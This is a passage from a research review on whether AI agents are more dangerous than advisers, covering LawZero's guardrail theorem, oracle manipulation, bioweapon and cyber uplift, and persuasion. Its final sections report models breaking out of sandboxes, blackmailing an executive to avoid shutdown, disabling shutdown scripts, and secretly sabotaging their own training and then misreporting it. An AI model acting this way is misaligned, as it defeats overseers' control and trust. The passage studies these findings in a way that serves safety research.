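where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) and α is a threshold that the designers choose. LawZero gives no figure for silence. If 30% is the total chance of harm after an answer and silence would leave it at 10%, the difference is 1.35. If the recipe is already all over the internet and silence would leave the chance at 29%, the difference is only 0.05, and a guardrail with α set at 0.5 would let the answer through. The rule is also sensitive to unlikely disasters. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand counts for 6.9, while a rise from 50% to 60% counts for 0.4.

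The rule assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. This is reasonable for questions about toxins but may be false in a control room where a line is overheating and the staff need a plan. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis. The designers also have to describe the harm they want to avoid, which is difficult in the same way as writing a goal for an agent. A flawed description should do less damage here, though, because the guardrail uses it only to block answers, and nothing in the Predictor's training pushes it to exploit gaps in the description.

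The same Predictor supplies both the answer and the estimate of harm. A Predictor that systematically underestimated danger would therefore weaken its own guardrail.

### The safety theorem

The main theorem in the 2026 paper puts an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, raises the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount compared with a system that never answers. These harms include a system copying itself to an outside server, or one person or system gaining control of vast resources.

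The argument begins with the claim that harms like these require many coordinated errors. The guardrail checks each answer, so the Predictor would have to underestimate the danger repeatedly, in ways that fit together.

Next, Bengio and colleagues hold that Predictors with such a pattern of errors are rare before training, when the network's connections are random. To make this precise, they group all possible Predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training.

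Finally, training shouldn't select for dangerous Predictors, because it never rewards consequences. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases their share within any band. The theorem then states that at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If at most one in a billion Predictors in each band is dangerous at the start, and training increases that share at most a thousandfold, the probability that the trained Predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million. In every band, that probability is at most C × R, the product of the two limits, so the same bound holds for all bands together.

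Almost everything therefore depends on whether C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can calculate either one directly in practice. The full safety argument assumes that:

- training moves the Predictor towards the posterior and includes enough questions about harm;
- dangerous Predictors are rare in every band at the start;
- training ignores consequences and doesn't concentrate on dangerous Predictors by accident;
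- nobody has chosen the prior or the data in order to steer the answers;
- a Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would be safe behind the guardrail, even though many answers that each pass the check could add up to a large risk;
- the scaffold makes its choices by explicit rules that people can audit.

They also state what the result leaves out:

- honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power;
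- dangers that the data don't reveal, so that even the exact posterior would miss them;
- misuse by people;
- hostile inputs designed to mislead the system;
- agents that someone builds on top of the Predictor;
- several Predictors interacting with one another.

Some of these exclusions cover ordinary disasters. For example, the theorem would not apply if the Predictor rated a plan for the power grid as safe because its data omitted a faulty relay, and half a country then lost power.

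### How rare are dangerous Predictors?

To show why R might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of many initially healthy users. Suppose this takes 100 wrong safety judgements for each of 100 users, and 1% of Predictors would make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

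They offer this figure only as a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors with a common cause would change the figure completely. If 1% of Predictors underestimated the harm of flattery, and this one mistake caused all 10,000 wrong judgements, the share would be 1%. Neural networks use much of the same internal machinery for similar questions, so many errors probably have common causes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in the paper's appendix, where they say the rarity "can collapse" if harmful errors coincide with common ways for a network to go wrong.

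A Predictor might have an even simpler defect and give the same estimate of harm whether the system answers or stays silent. The difference between the two estimates would then always be zero, so the guardrail would never withhold anything. Training on questions about harm should penalise this defect, which is why the argument requires such questions. Still, a single fault of this kind could let a toxin recipe through, whereas helping a system escape from its operators would also require the Predictor to give answers that pushed events in that direction. The rarity argument is therefore stronger for harms that require a long plan than for those that require only a failed check.

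Measuring R is also difficult. Random networks almost never predict well, so the bands that matter most for a finished system are nearly empty at the start. Sampling them directly would mean generating random networks until one happened to predict as well as a trained one. On the online forum LessWrong, a commenter discussing the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues said people probably wouldn't consider this procedure safer than ordinary training. The remark isn't evidence that R is large, but it does suggest that dangerous networks aren't obviously rare.

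Bengio and colleagues propose testing their claim that R is small by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar accuracy. Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute the claim, but finding none would not confirm it, because the search might have missed them.

A weaker result doesn't depend on C being small. As computing power grows, the Predictor should come ever closer to the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor eventually will be too. This is why Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that more computing power would make Scientist AI safer, whereas they expect it to make agents more dangerous. However, the result doesn't cover the period before the Predictor gets close to the posterior, and every real system will be in that period.

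### What LawZero has built so far

The case for the Predictor is still theoretical. The 2026 paper contains no experiments, and Bengio and colleagues leave tests of the data sorting, the Predictor's caution and its grasp of factual language to future work. They cite a 2022 method for learning causal structure as an early implementation of part of the approach. They also say the finished Predictor should not be built from an existing language model, because that model could bring along goals it learned by imitation. But retraining such a model on sorted data could give early evidence of whether the method improves safety and reasoning.

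In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that the work would require a lot of engineering, more staff and more computing power over the next year or two. LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors and hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government help. A Predictor on the scale of the leading models would cost billions. Bengio suggested that the design might also prove more capable than current models. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would then presumably be investing in it. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that competition kept the companies focused on small changes to their existing systems.

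LawZero intends to build a guardrail for existing agents first, and then an agent of its own. Bengio told Wiblin that an honest predictor could answer questions such as how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. A system that chose its actions using these answers would be an agent. Bengio believes a modified form of training would give it the same kind of guarantee, though the published theorem doesn't provide one for such an agent.

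### When a classifier of chess moves becomes a player

The plan to build an agent out of predictions recalls LessWrong user raymond d's earlier objection to the 2025 paper. The paper considers a chess engine goal-directed, but not a classifier. raymond d argued that it would be easy to train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality. If people then call its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications", it is playing chess, although nothing inside it has changed. On this view, the paper draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems and overstates how robust the safety of its approach would be.

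In the comments below the announcement by Bengio and colleagues, another user replied by ranking systems by how likely their training is to produce a dangerous agent. The likelihood rises the more the training rewards outcomes, the longer the period over which it measures them, and the tighter the feedback loop between the system and the world. It also depends on how much of the world lies between the system and the outcome. The top of the ranking is a system that takes many actions a second for years and is rewarded according to a company's share price. Reinforcement learning for current language models is much lower, because it rewards outcomes over shorter periods and with looser ties to the outside world. Systems whose score depends directly on their outputs, and hardly at all on later events, are at the bottom.

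The chess classifier's place on this spectrum depends on where its ratings come from. If it learns from a fixed book of expert ratings, it is near the bottom. If it plays thousands of games and its developers adjust it after each win or loss, it is higher up. The two versions might choose identical moves, but only the second's outputs have been selected for what they achieve. Neither is dangerous, because both deal only with positions on a board. The difference would matter for a system that can consider anything in the world, including its own off-switch.

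The critic agreed that there was a spectrum and called the direction promising, but expected agents to emerge more easily. Someone could build one by accident once a predictor's answers regularly led to actions. A system trained to predict agents would also learn how agents reach their goals, so a model that had learned to predict deceivers might apply the same pattern to its own behavior. Separating facts from claims is meant to prevent that last step, but this needs to be tested in experiments, because predicting people well requires knowing how deception works.

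According to raymond d, a superintelligent predictor might also be able to choose between several models of the world that all fit the data but give different answers. The posterior leaves no such choice, since it combines all the models and weights each by its probability. But a real Predictor only approximates the posterior, and the errors in that approximation could leave it some freedom to choose. The theorem is meant to show that this freedom is harmless.

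A third commenter went further and argued that a system is an agent if people act on its advice in any way. The reply was that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes even when people try to prevent them. Suppose the grid engineer announces that she will always do the opposite of what the system recommends. A system that selects its words to keep the power on would start recommending the wrong plan so that she would carry out the right one. A Predictor that estimates how likely a plan is to work if someone carries it out would give the same figure as before. The third commenter's claim therefore fails, because acting on the Predictor's answers doesn't give it the property that makes agents worrying.

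But the discussion left open the case where someone asks an oracle what code to put into a robot and installs whatever comes back. Even if the oracle's training rewarded only truth, the code may be the result of a powerful search for whatever achieves the goal the person gave. The best code for that goal may do damage that the person never asked about. An honest Predictor would reveal the damage if asked, but the person has to know what to ask.

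The chess objection confirms that the model alone doesn't determine whether the system is an agent, but it doesn't refute the claim that some ways of training are less likely than others to produce hidden goals. That claim supports the view that advisers are less likely than agents to have hidden goals, but not that they can't have them.

Even the difference in likelihood might shrink in practice. One commenter pointed out that if systems near the bottom of the spectrum need more computing power to reach the same ability, the extra computing power might bring back some of the agency that the training method had avoided. The commenter wanted someone to work out the net effect, and suspected that it would depend on the ability and might take experiments to determine.

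## Can advice alone lead to a catastrophe?

Advice can lead to harm in two ways. An adviser may steer people by giving whichever answers will make them bring about some outcome. Or it may answer honestly, and people may use its answers to cause harm, deliberately or by mistake. LawZero's training method defends only against steering, so an honest Predictor would still help a poisoner if its guardrail failed.

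An adviser with goals might be able to cause any catastrophe that an agent could, by using its answers to steer people. Suppose an adviser has picked up the goal of staying in operation, and it escapes just by talking, because its answers lead a technician to copy it to an outside server. If this is possible, an adviser with goals differs from an agent only in how likely it is to succeed. Agents might still be able to cause some catastrophe that advisers without goals can't.

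### Plans that nobody can check

In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky argued that even a program that only finds a good plan and displays it has hidden dangers. A driver can check a route from Google Maps because the driver knows what roads are. But when the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the true reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Yudkowsky also imagined a planner that prints a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Biologists couldn't confirm this by reading the sequence. Software can now predict the folded shapes of many proteins, but biologists who used it to check the planner's prediction would be trusting another program.

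The plan may also have features that nobody requested. A planner cannot examine every possible plan, so it returns a good one that its search happened to find. Yudkowsky pointed out that the result depends on the search method as well as on the user's goal.

One obvious remedy, requiring plans that people can understand, creates a new problem because the program then has to choose its words for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will soon die of it and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and takes his own life, which meets the request by getting rid of the disease without any spending on treatment.

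Programmers could avoid this by having the program choose a plan based on its expected results, then describe it using a separate, fixed procedure that doesn't depend on how the reader will react. This removes the incentive in the patient's case, but it doesn't guarantee that the reader will understand the description.

However, people can sometimes test a plan without understanding it. Researchers could try the cancer protein on cells, then on animals, then on a few volunteers. They would have no similar small-scale test for a plan to reorganise the world economy. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore most convincing for plans that are both too complex to follow and impossible to test on a small scale. He said only that he had made little progress in working out exactly what sending plans through a person achieves, not that it achieves nothing.

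### When the best plan is to build an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2012 paper on oracles, described another way for an AI planner to go wrong. A realistic plan has to use the resources the AI's owner controls, such as money, energy and staff. The AI is itself one of those resources, and a uniquely effective one. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the AI gets smarter.

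The argument doesn't depend on the AI wanting anything, despite the word "want" in the title. If the grid staff ask how to keep the power on all year, an honest planner with no goals might reply that they should connect it to the breakers, because it can respond in milliseconds and they can't. The staff can refuse, but many companies have given AI systems direct control without any AI suggesting it. Armstrong was more worried about plans that would give an AI this kind of control without mentioning it. A long plan might create an agent as a side effect, or lead people to consult the AI constantly and always do as it recommends.

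One commenter on the post objected that a tool told to do a finite task and then stop would have no reason to create an agent that keeps going. The reply was that a program can suggest a plan and stop, but the plan can be to build an agent. Another commenter expected advanced tools to develop gradually from earlier ones that hadn't turned themselves into agents. That record would be reassuring only if the earlier tools had been clever enough to identify that option.

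Whether the planner would hide such a plan depends on its training. Hiding an unpopular step can raise its reward if developers reward plans that people carry out successfully, but lowers it if they reward only accurate descriptions of what each plan would do. Armstrong's conclusion is therefore a serious problem for oracles trained on results. For one trained only to predict accurately, the concern is mainly what people will do with a truthful answer.

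### A forecast that causes a bank run

Rewarding accuracy can itself lead a system to steer events if its forecasts affect them. Suppose a system publishes the probability that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank this week. If the published figure is low, depositors stay calm and a run happens 5% of the time. If it is high, they panic and a run happens 99% of the time. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would then both be accurate.

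Developers often grade forecasts with the logarithmic score. The loss is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened, and a smaller loss is better. The expected losses are:

- for a forecast of 5%: −0.05 × ln(0.05) − 0.95 × ln(0.95) ≈ 0.199
- for a forecast of 99%: −0.99 × ln(0.99) − 0.01 × ln(0.01) ≈ 0.056

The high forecast earns the better score because a near-certain run is easier to predict than a week that will probably be calm. If developers keep adjusting the system to reduce the loss measured after its forecasts are published, they reward it for causing the run. Squared error also favors the high forecast, which has an expected loss of 0.0099, compared with 0.0475 for the low one.

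This can happen even if the system doesn't value power or survival, but the system does have to discover the advantage during training. That is unlikely if it makes one forecast about one bank, and much more likely if it publishes thousands of forecasts a day and its developers retrain it on the results.

The developers could add a penalty of 1 to the loss whenever a run occurs. The expected losses would become 0.249 for the low forecast and 1.046 for the high one, so the system would choose the low forecast. But the penalty would also give the system a goal in the outside world, to prevent runs, and it might learn to understate a real danger to keep depositors calm.

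### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a different solution in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), a "counterfactual oracle" that answers as though nobody will read its answers. For example, a random device might put one forecast in a hundred into a sealed file. The developers wait to see what happens and then grade only the sealed forecasts. People read the other 99, but these never affect the system's reward. If a run would happen 6% of the time without any forecast, the system's best answer is 6%, and it gains nothing from causing a panic.

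This makes the system less useful in several ways. One is that its answers describe a world in which nobody has seen them. Such answers are enough to warn that a power line will trip tonight unless someone acts, but they don't help a bank supervisor who wants to know whether publishing a forecast would start a run.

Grading also becomes slow. If the system makes 200 forecasts about banks in a year, the developers can expect to grade about two of them. A sealed plan is harder to grade than a sealed forecast because nobody carries it out.

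Removing the incentive doesn't remove the effect either. If the bank is in such trouble that a run has a 40% chance of happening anyway, publishing that honest figure may make the run certain. Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design leaves little room for manipulation by limiting an oracle to a short list of answers, but even a choice between "low" and "high" would be enough to start this run.

LawZero's training grades the Predictor against fixed records, which removes the same incentive without sealed files. The supervisor could then ask how likely a run would be after each possible announcement. This restores much of the lost usefulness, but the supervisor is now the one choosing an announcement for its effects.

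### Help with biological weapons

Better training can't stop people from misusing a true answer. Researchers have studied this problem most closely for biological weapons, where they measure "uplift", or how much better people do with an AI model than with the internet alone.

The largest public laboratory trial found that large language models (LLMs) gave novices little extra help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with or without LLMs. The models had no safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

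This result is less reassuring than it looks, because so few people in either group finished. The group with models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, including growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although these differences could have been due to chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that the models made success less likely. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

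Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the trial participants' chats and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. Some people had taken the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that no text can provide. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and a method for joining them before the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them succeeded. But many had also requested wrong pieces, and only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate for the practical step may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

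Even 2025 models helped novices a lot with biology tasks done on a computer, where hands-on skill doesn't matter. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of these tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't getting the best out of them.

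Results from trials of attack planning vary widely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 experiment with 15 teams that found no significant effect and a later controlled trial that found 2.53-fold uplift from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either Reflection's new model or a rival. The company concluded that neither model materially helped novices. It also reported that the result wasn't statistically significant and that one participant was a major outlier, so the trial can't rule out a moderate effect.

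Users with more training or resources may be more dangerous than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more than novices because they can ask precise questions and recognise poor answers. Anthropic judged in 2026 that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups that wanted to make such weapons.

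Even a large uplift in the laboratory wouldn't raise the risk of an outbreak by the same factor, since an attacker also needs materials, money and a motive. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the doubling would come from an AI's answers alone, and it would matter a great deal for a disaster that could kill millions.

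Agents could still add to the biological risk that advisers already create. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that coding agents can now do some biological design work, which lets experts test many more designs and gives less skilled people access to specialised software.

### Persuasion

An adviser that steers people has to persuade them, so its danger depends partly on how persuasive AI can be. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a short conversation with a model. Conversations were roughly 40% to 50% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and more than a third of the change in agreement remained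 a month later.

The researchers estimated that a model optimised for persuasion would shift opinion by about 16 percentage points on average, and by 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Training for persuasion and instructing the model to give plenty of information each increased persuasion more than tailoring the message to the individual did. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, and in the most persuasive set-up about 30% of their factual claims were wrong. Developers who reward an adviser for changing minds may therefore get one that misleads people, even if they never asked for that.

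Persuasion can also work through accurate information. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello and colleagues had a model talk with 2,190 Americans and argue against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Participants' belief in their theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

Persuading a trained technician to break a security rule is much harder than shifting answers to a survey question by 16 points. Most participants had little at stake, and nobody had warned them that the model might be trying to manipulate them for its own ends. But a superintelligent adviser could be far more persuasive than these models, and it might talk to millions of people. It would need to persuade only one of them to copy it to another server. Operators can make this harder by limiting who talks to the system and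 having others check the conversations, but such limits are difficult to apply to a product with a billion users.

### Advice in a military crisis

A war could kill enough people to be a catastrophe even if humans gave every order, so researchers have tested what language models recommend in simulated crises.

In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), Benjamin Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 foreign-policy scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Two governments using different models could therefore get different advice about the same crisis, without either knowing that its choice of model had affected the advice.

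In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had teams drawn from 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and used language models to simulate the same teams' decisions. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The models' choices also depended on whether they decided for a team directly or first simulated a discussion among its members.

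More recent models have not been reliably more cautious. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three of them played opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in nearly all of the games. However, the models were making decisions rather than advising, and no lives were at stake, so it is unclear whether they would give more careful advice to a real president.

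The danger also depends on whether leaders follow the advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults from nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, not generals, and identifying an aircraft is much simpler than judging a diplomatic crisis. None of these experiments shows how often leaders would start wars because of a model's advice, but they do show that the advice can be aggressive and that some people would trust it too readily.

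### Losing control without a rebellion

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe that requires no attack, war or deception. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to pass them on. If AI does more of this work at lower cost, institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to serve them.

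People would still have votes and money, but these would count for less. Companies that earned most of their income without human workers could use it to lobby for laws that suited them, and AI-written news and entertainment could make those laws popular. Each change would make the next harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues believe people could permanently lose their influence over society this way, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

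Much of this depends on AI that acts, because a company can't replace a driver with a system that only describes how to drive. Under an advice-only rule, a person would have to make each decision. But suppose a bank employee approves 300 loans a day on an AI adviser's recommendation, with 90 seconds for each. If the employee always agrees, they contribute only a signature, which almost anyone could provide, so they have little bargaining power. They can still refuse to sign or go on strike, which gives people some influence they would lose if an agent approved the loans.

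Kulveit and colleagues describe a chain of plausible causes, but no experiment has tested the whole chain. People might notice the trend and vote for higher taxes on AI companies or for limits on automation while their votes still mattered. An advice-only rule would give them more time, but they might not use it.

### Cyberattacks

The ability to act, by itself, adds a great deal to the danger of AI cyberattacks. An intruder has to try something, read the result and try something else, often thousands of times. An AI that only advises can suggest each step, but a person has to carry it out and report back.

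The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well models do this work alone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools.

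The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company might have noticed and stopped the intrusion. The test measured only what the models could do alone, so it doesn't show how well a person would have done with the models as advisers.

A rough calculation shows why the difference could be large. If an attack takes 2,000 commands and a person needs two minutes to enter each one and copy back the result, one attack would take that person about 67 hours, and a hundred would take more than three years of full-time work. A hundred runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $16,800 at the median cost in AISI's test, and they could all happen at once. An attacker who only gets advice from an AI could still seriously damage one important target, such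 as a power company, but attacking hundreds of targets together would require many more people, and any of them might make a mistake or go to the police.

### What an advice-only rule would change

If governments required every highly capable AI system to leave all actions to people, and everyone obeyed, the rule would prevent catastrophes in which AI systems take every step. Agents running two neighbouring power grids couldn't react to each other's errors and black out a continent before anyone noticed, and a system couldn't copy itself across the internet without human help.

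For other dangers, the rule would lower the risk but not remove it. Large cyberattacks would need more people and more time. A misaligned adviser would have to persuade someone to help it, and its messages would leave a record that others could check. People would lose influence over the economy more slowly if companies still needed them to approve decisions. In each case, the benefit would shrink if people approved whatever the adviser recommended. It would also shrink if some people ignored the rule, because a little scaffold code is enough to turn a stolen adviser into an agent.

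Limiting AI systems to advice would do little about harm that people cause by acting on honest answers. A trained biologist could still use an adviser to plan an attack, though without an agent to do the design work. A president could still follow bad advice into a nuclear war, and an accurate forecast could still start a bank run. Reducing these risks depends on measures that apply to both advisers and agents, such as refusing to answer dangerous questions and checking orders for synthetic DNA.

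## What have tests and incidents involving AI agents shown?

To find out whether acting makes an AI system more dangerous than advising, researchers would ideally change one thing at a time. They can give a model the same request twice, once as a chatbot and once with tools, to see how being able to act matters. They can also test a model before and after training it on agent tasks to see whether the training changes its behavior. Several groups have made comparisons of both kinds. Most staged tests and all the real incidents lack such a comparison, but they involve longer tasks and higher stakes.

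### The same model with and without tools

Models sometimes refuse a harmful request in chat but carry it out when they have tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared five models in chat and with tools, using 2,304 prompts. In the worst case, a model made the tool call for 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. A model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted how safely it used tools.

The same study looked inside the models for a cause. In four of the five models, a signal that accompanies refusals in chat was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Unsafe tool calls were more likely when the signal was weaker. But restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, so something else about having tools must also matter.

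The scaffold can make a large difference too. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models on their own with the same models inside agents built for scientific work. In one case, the agent DrugAgent raised the success rate of harmful requests by 70 percentage points and lowered the model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, by 34 points. The scaffold may have changed the model's input so much that its safety training no longer applied. This explanation is more likely than greater skill at pursuing goals, because the agent was also worse at science.

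*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that merely letting five models look up outside information lowered their refusal rates on all four sets of test questions. Some then refused harmful requests about as rarely as versions altered to stop them refusing. Instructing the models to be safe only partly restored their refusal rates. A model that looks something up and then answers is still an adviser, so some of the difference in refusal rates between chat models and agents comes from giving the model more text to work with.

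Counting every refusal as caution can also exaggerate the difference between chatbots and agents, since a chatbot may decline to send a threatening email only because it can't send email. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separated refusals that cited harm from those that cited a lack of tools. *AgentHarm* (2024) avoided the problem by rewriting its harmful tasks so that a chatbot could complete them without tools. GPT-4o and the Claude models still refused the chat versions more often than the agent versions.

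In all these studies a person asked for something harmful, so they are about misuse. They suggest that turning a chatbot into an agent weakens its safeguards as well as adding capabilities. They don't show whether agents develop harmful goals of their own.

### Before and after training on agent tasks

Training on harmless tasks can also weaken safeguards. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained models on ordinary agent tasks such as navigating websites. Afterwards, the models completed more harmful tasks and refused fewer. They had become much more likely to begin a response by starting the task, which looks more like a habit of carrying out tasks than a new goal.

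*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) found something similar in Qwen and Llama models that had learned to use a search engine through reinforcement learning. The models usually turned a harmful request into a harmless search. But if a trigger made them search before they could refuse, the safety of their searches fell by up to 68.6% compared with the same models before this training. The researchers then changed the training reward to penalise moving towards harmful searches, which restored the original level of safety without making the models less accurate.

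A general loss of safety is also distinct from misalignment. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained models on synthetic records of agents at work. All the trained models, including those trained on harmless records, got worse by similar amounts on general safety tests, but they differed clearly in how often they misbehaved as agents. Removing the harmful actions from the records didn't remove the misbehaviour. Its source was spread through the rest of the data, and the researchers couldn't say exactly where.

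The experiment closest to the argument about unintended goals studied reward hacking, which means earning a reward by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models with large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 sets of tasks that they knew a model could cheat on. The tasks came from real training runs, but the researchers left out the usual efforts to prevent cheating.

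Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in simulated security tests. Afterwards it broke out of its sandbox (the sealed-off computer meant to contain it), stole login details and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. In one simulation it attacked a system after describing that system as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward.

This supports the premise that training can give a system goals nobody chose. It also bears on Cohen's claim that advanced agents will aim at reward, because the model's written reasoning showed a strong drive to satisfy whatever was grading it. But Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation or of seeking reward beyond the current task, and the model seemed well behaved when it had no clear grader. An agent that seeks reward only for its current task has no reason to guard that reward for ever. It is still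 dangerous, partly because ordinary tests would probably miss the problem.

The same model also gave advice on making biological weapons when it predicted that a grader would reward it for doing so. Training on results had therefore corrupted its answers as well as its actions, so taking away such a model's tools would solve only part of the problem. This finding fits LawZero's view that rewarding outcomes causes the problem.

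### Blackmail, shutdown and sabotage in staged tests

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, the best-known staged test, put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

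Critics said the scenario was contrived because it supplied a threat, a secret and few other ways out. The study gave some support to the worry that models behave differently when they recognise a test, but unexpectedly, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive less often when it thought it was being tested. In a version that asked it to consider whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in only 6.5% of those where it concluded it was in a test. So recognising a test may make a model look safer than it is.

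Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested a simpler kind of resistance in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models a series of easy problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown program in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish, and some did so even when told not to interfere. The rate depended heavily on the wording and position of the instructions.

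Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the models were resolving a conflict between two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told Gemini 2.5 Pro that the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting, so a general drive to survive is an unlikely explanation for its behaviour. But an agent that disables its off-switch to finish some arithmetic is still a problem, and the argument about instrumental goals does not depend on the agent valuing survival for its own sake.

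These disputes are typical. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, list five criticisms of such tests:

- models may recognise them and behave differently;
- the set-ups are unrealistic or push models towards bad behaviour;
- many produce striking anecdotes without testing a hypothesis;
- they may show that a model can misbehave when prompted, not that it tends to;
- they can't show how often misbehaviour happens in real use.

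Newer tests have answered some but not all of these criticisms. Anthropic has since reported that its models behave much better on the original blackmail tests, so Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote new scenarios for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one, a fictional laboratory plans training that would remove some of a model's ability to report on its own states. The agent running the experiments has objected, and the project leader has overruled it.

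In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file so that the training would have no effect, then reported that everything had gone normally. It admitted this only when the project leader asked direct questions. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs combined. Most of those ten sometimes blocked or changed the experiment openly.

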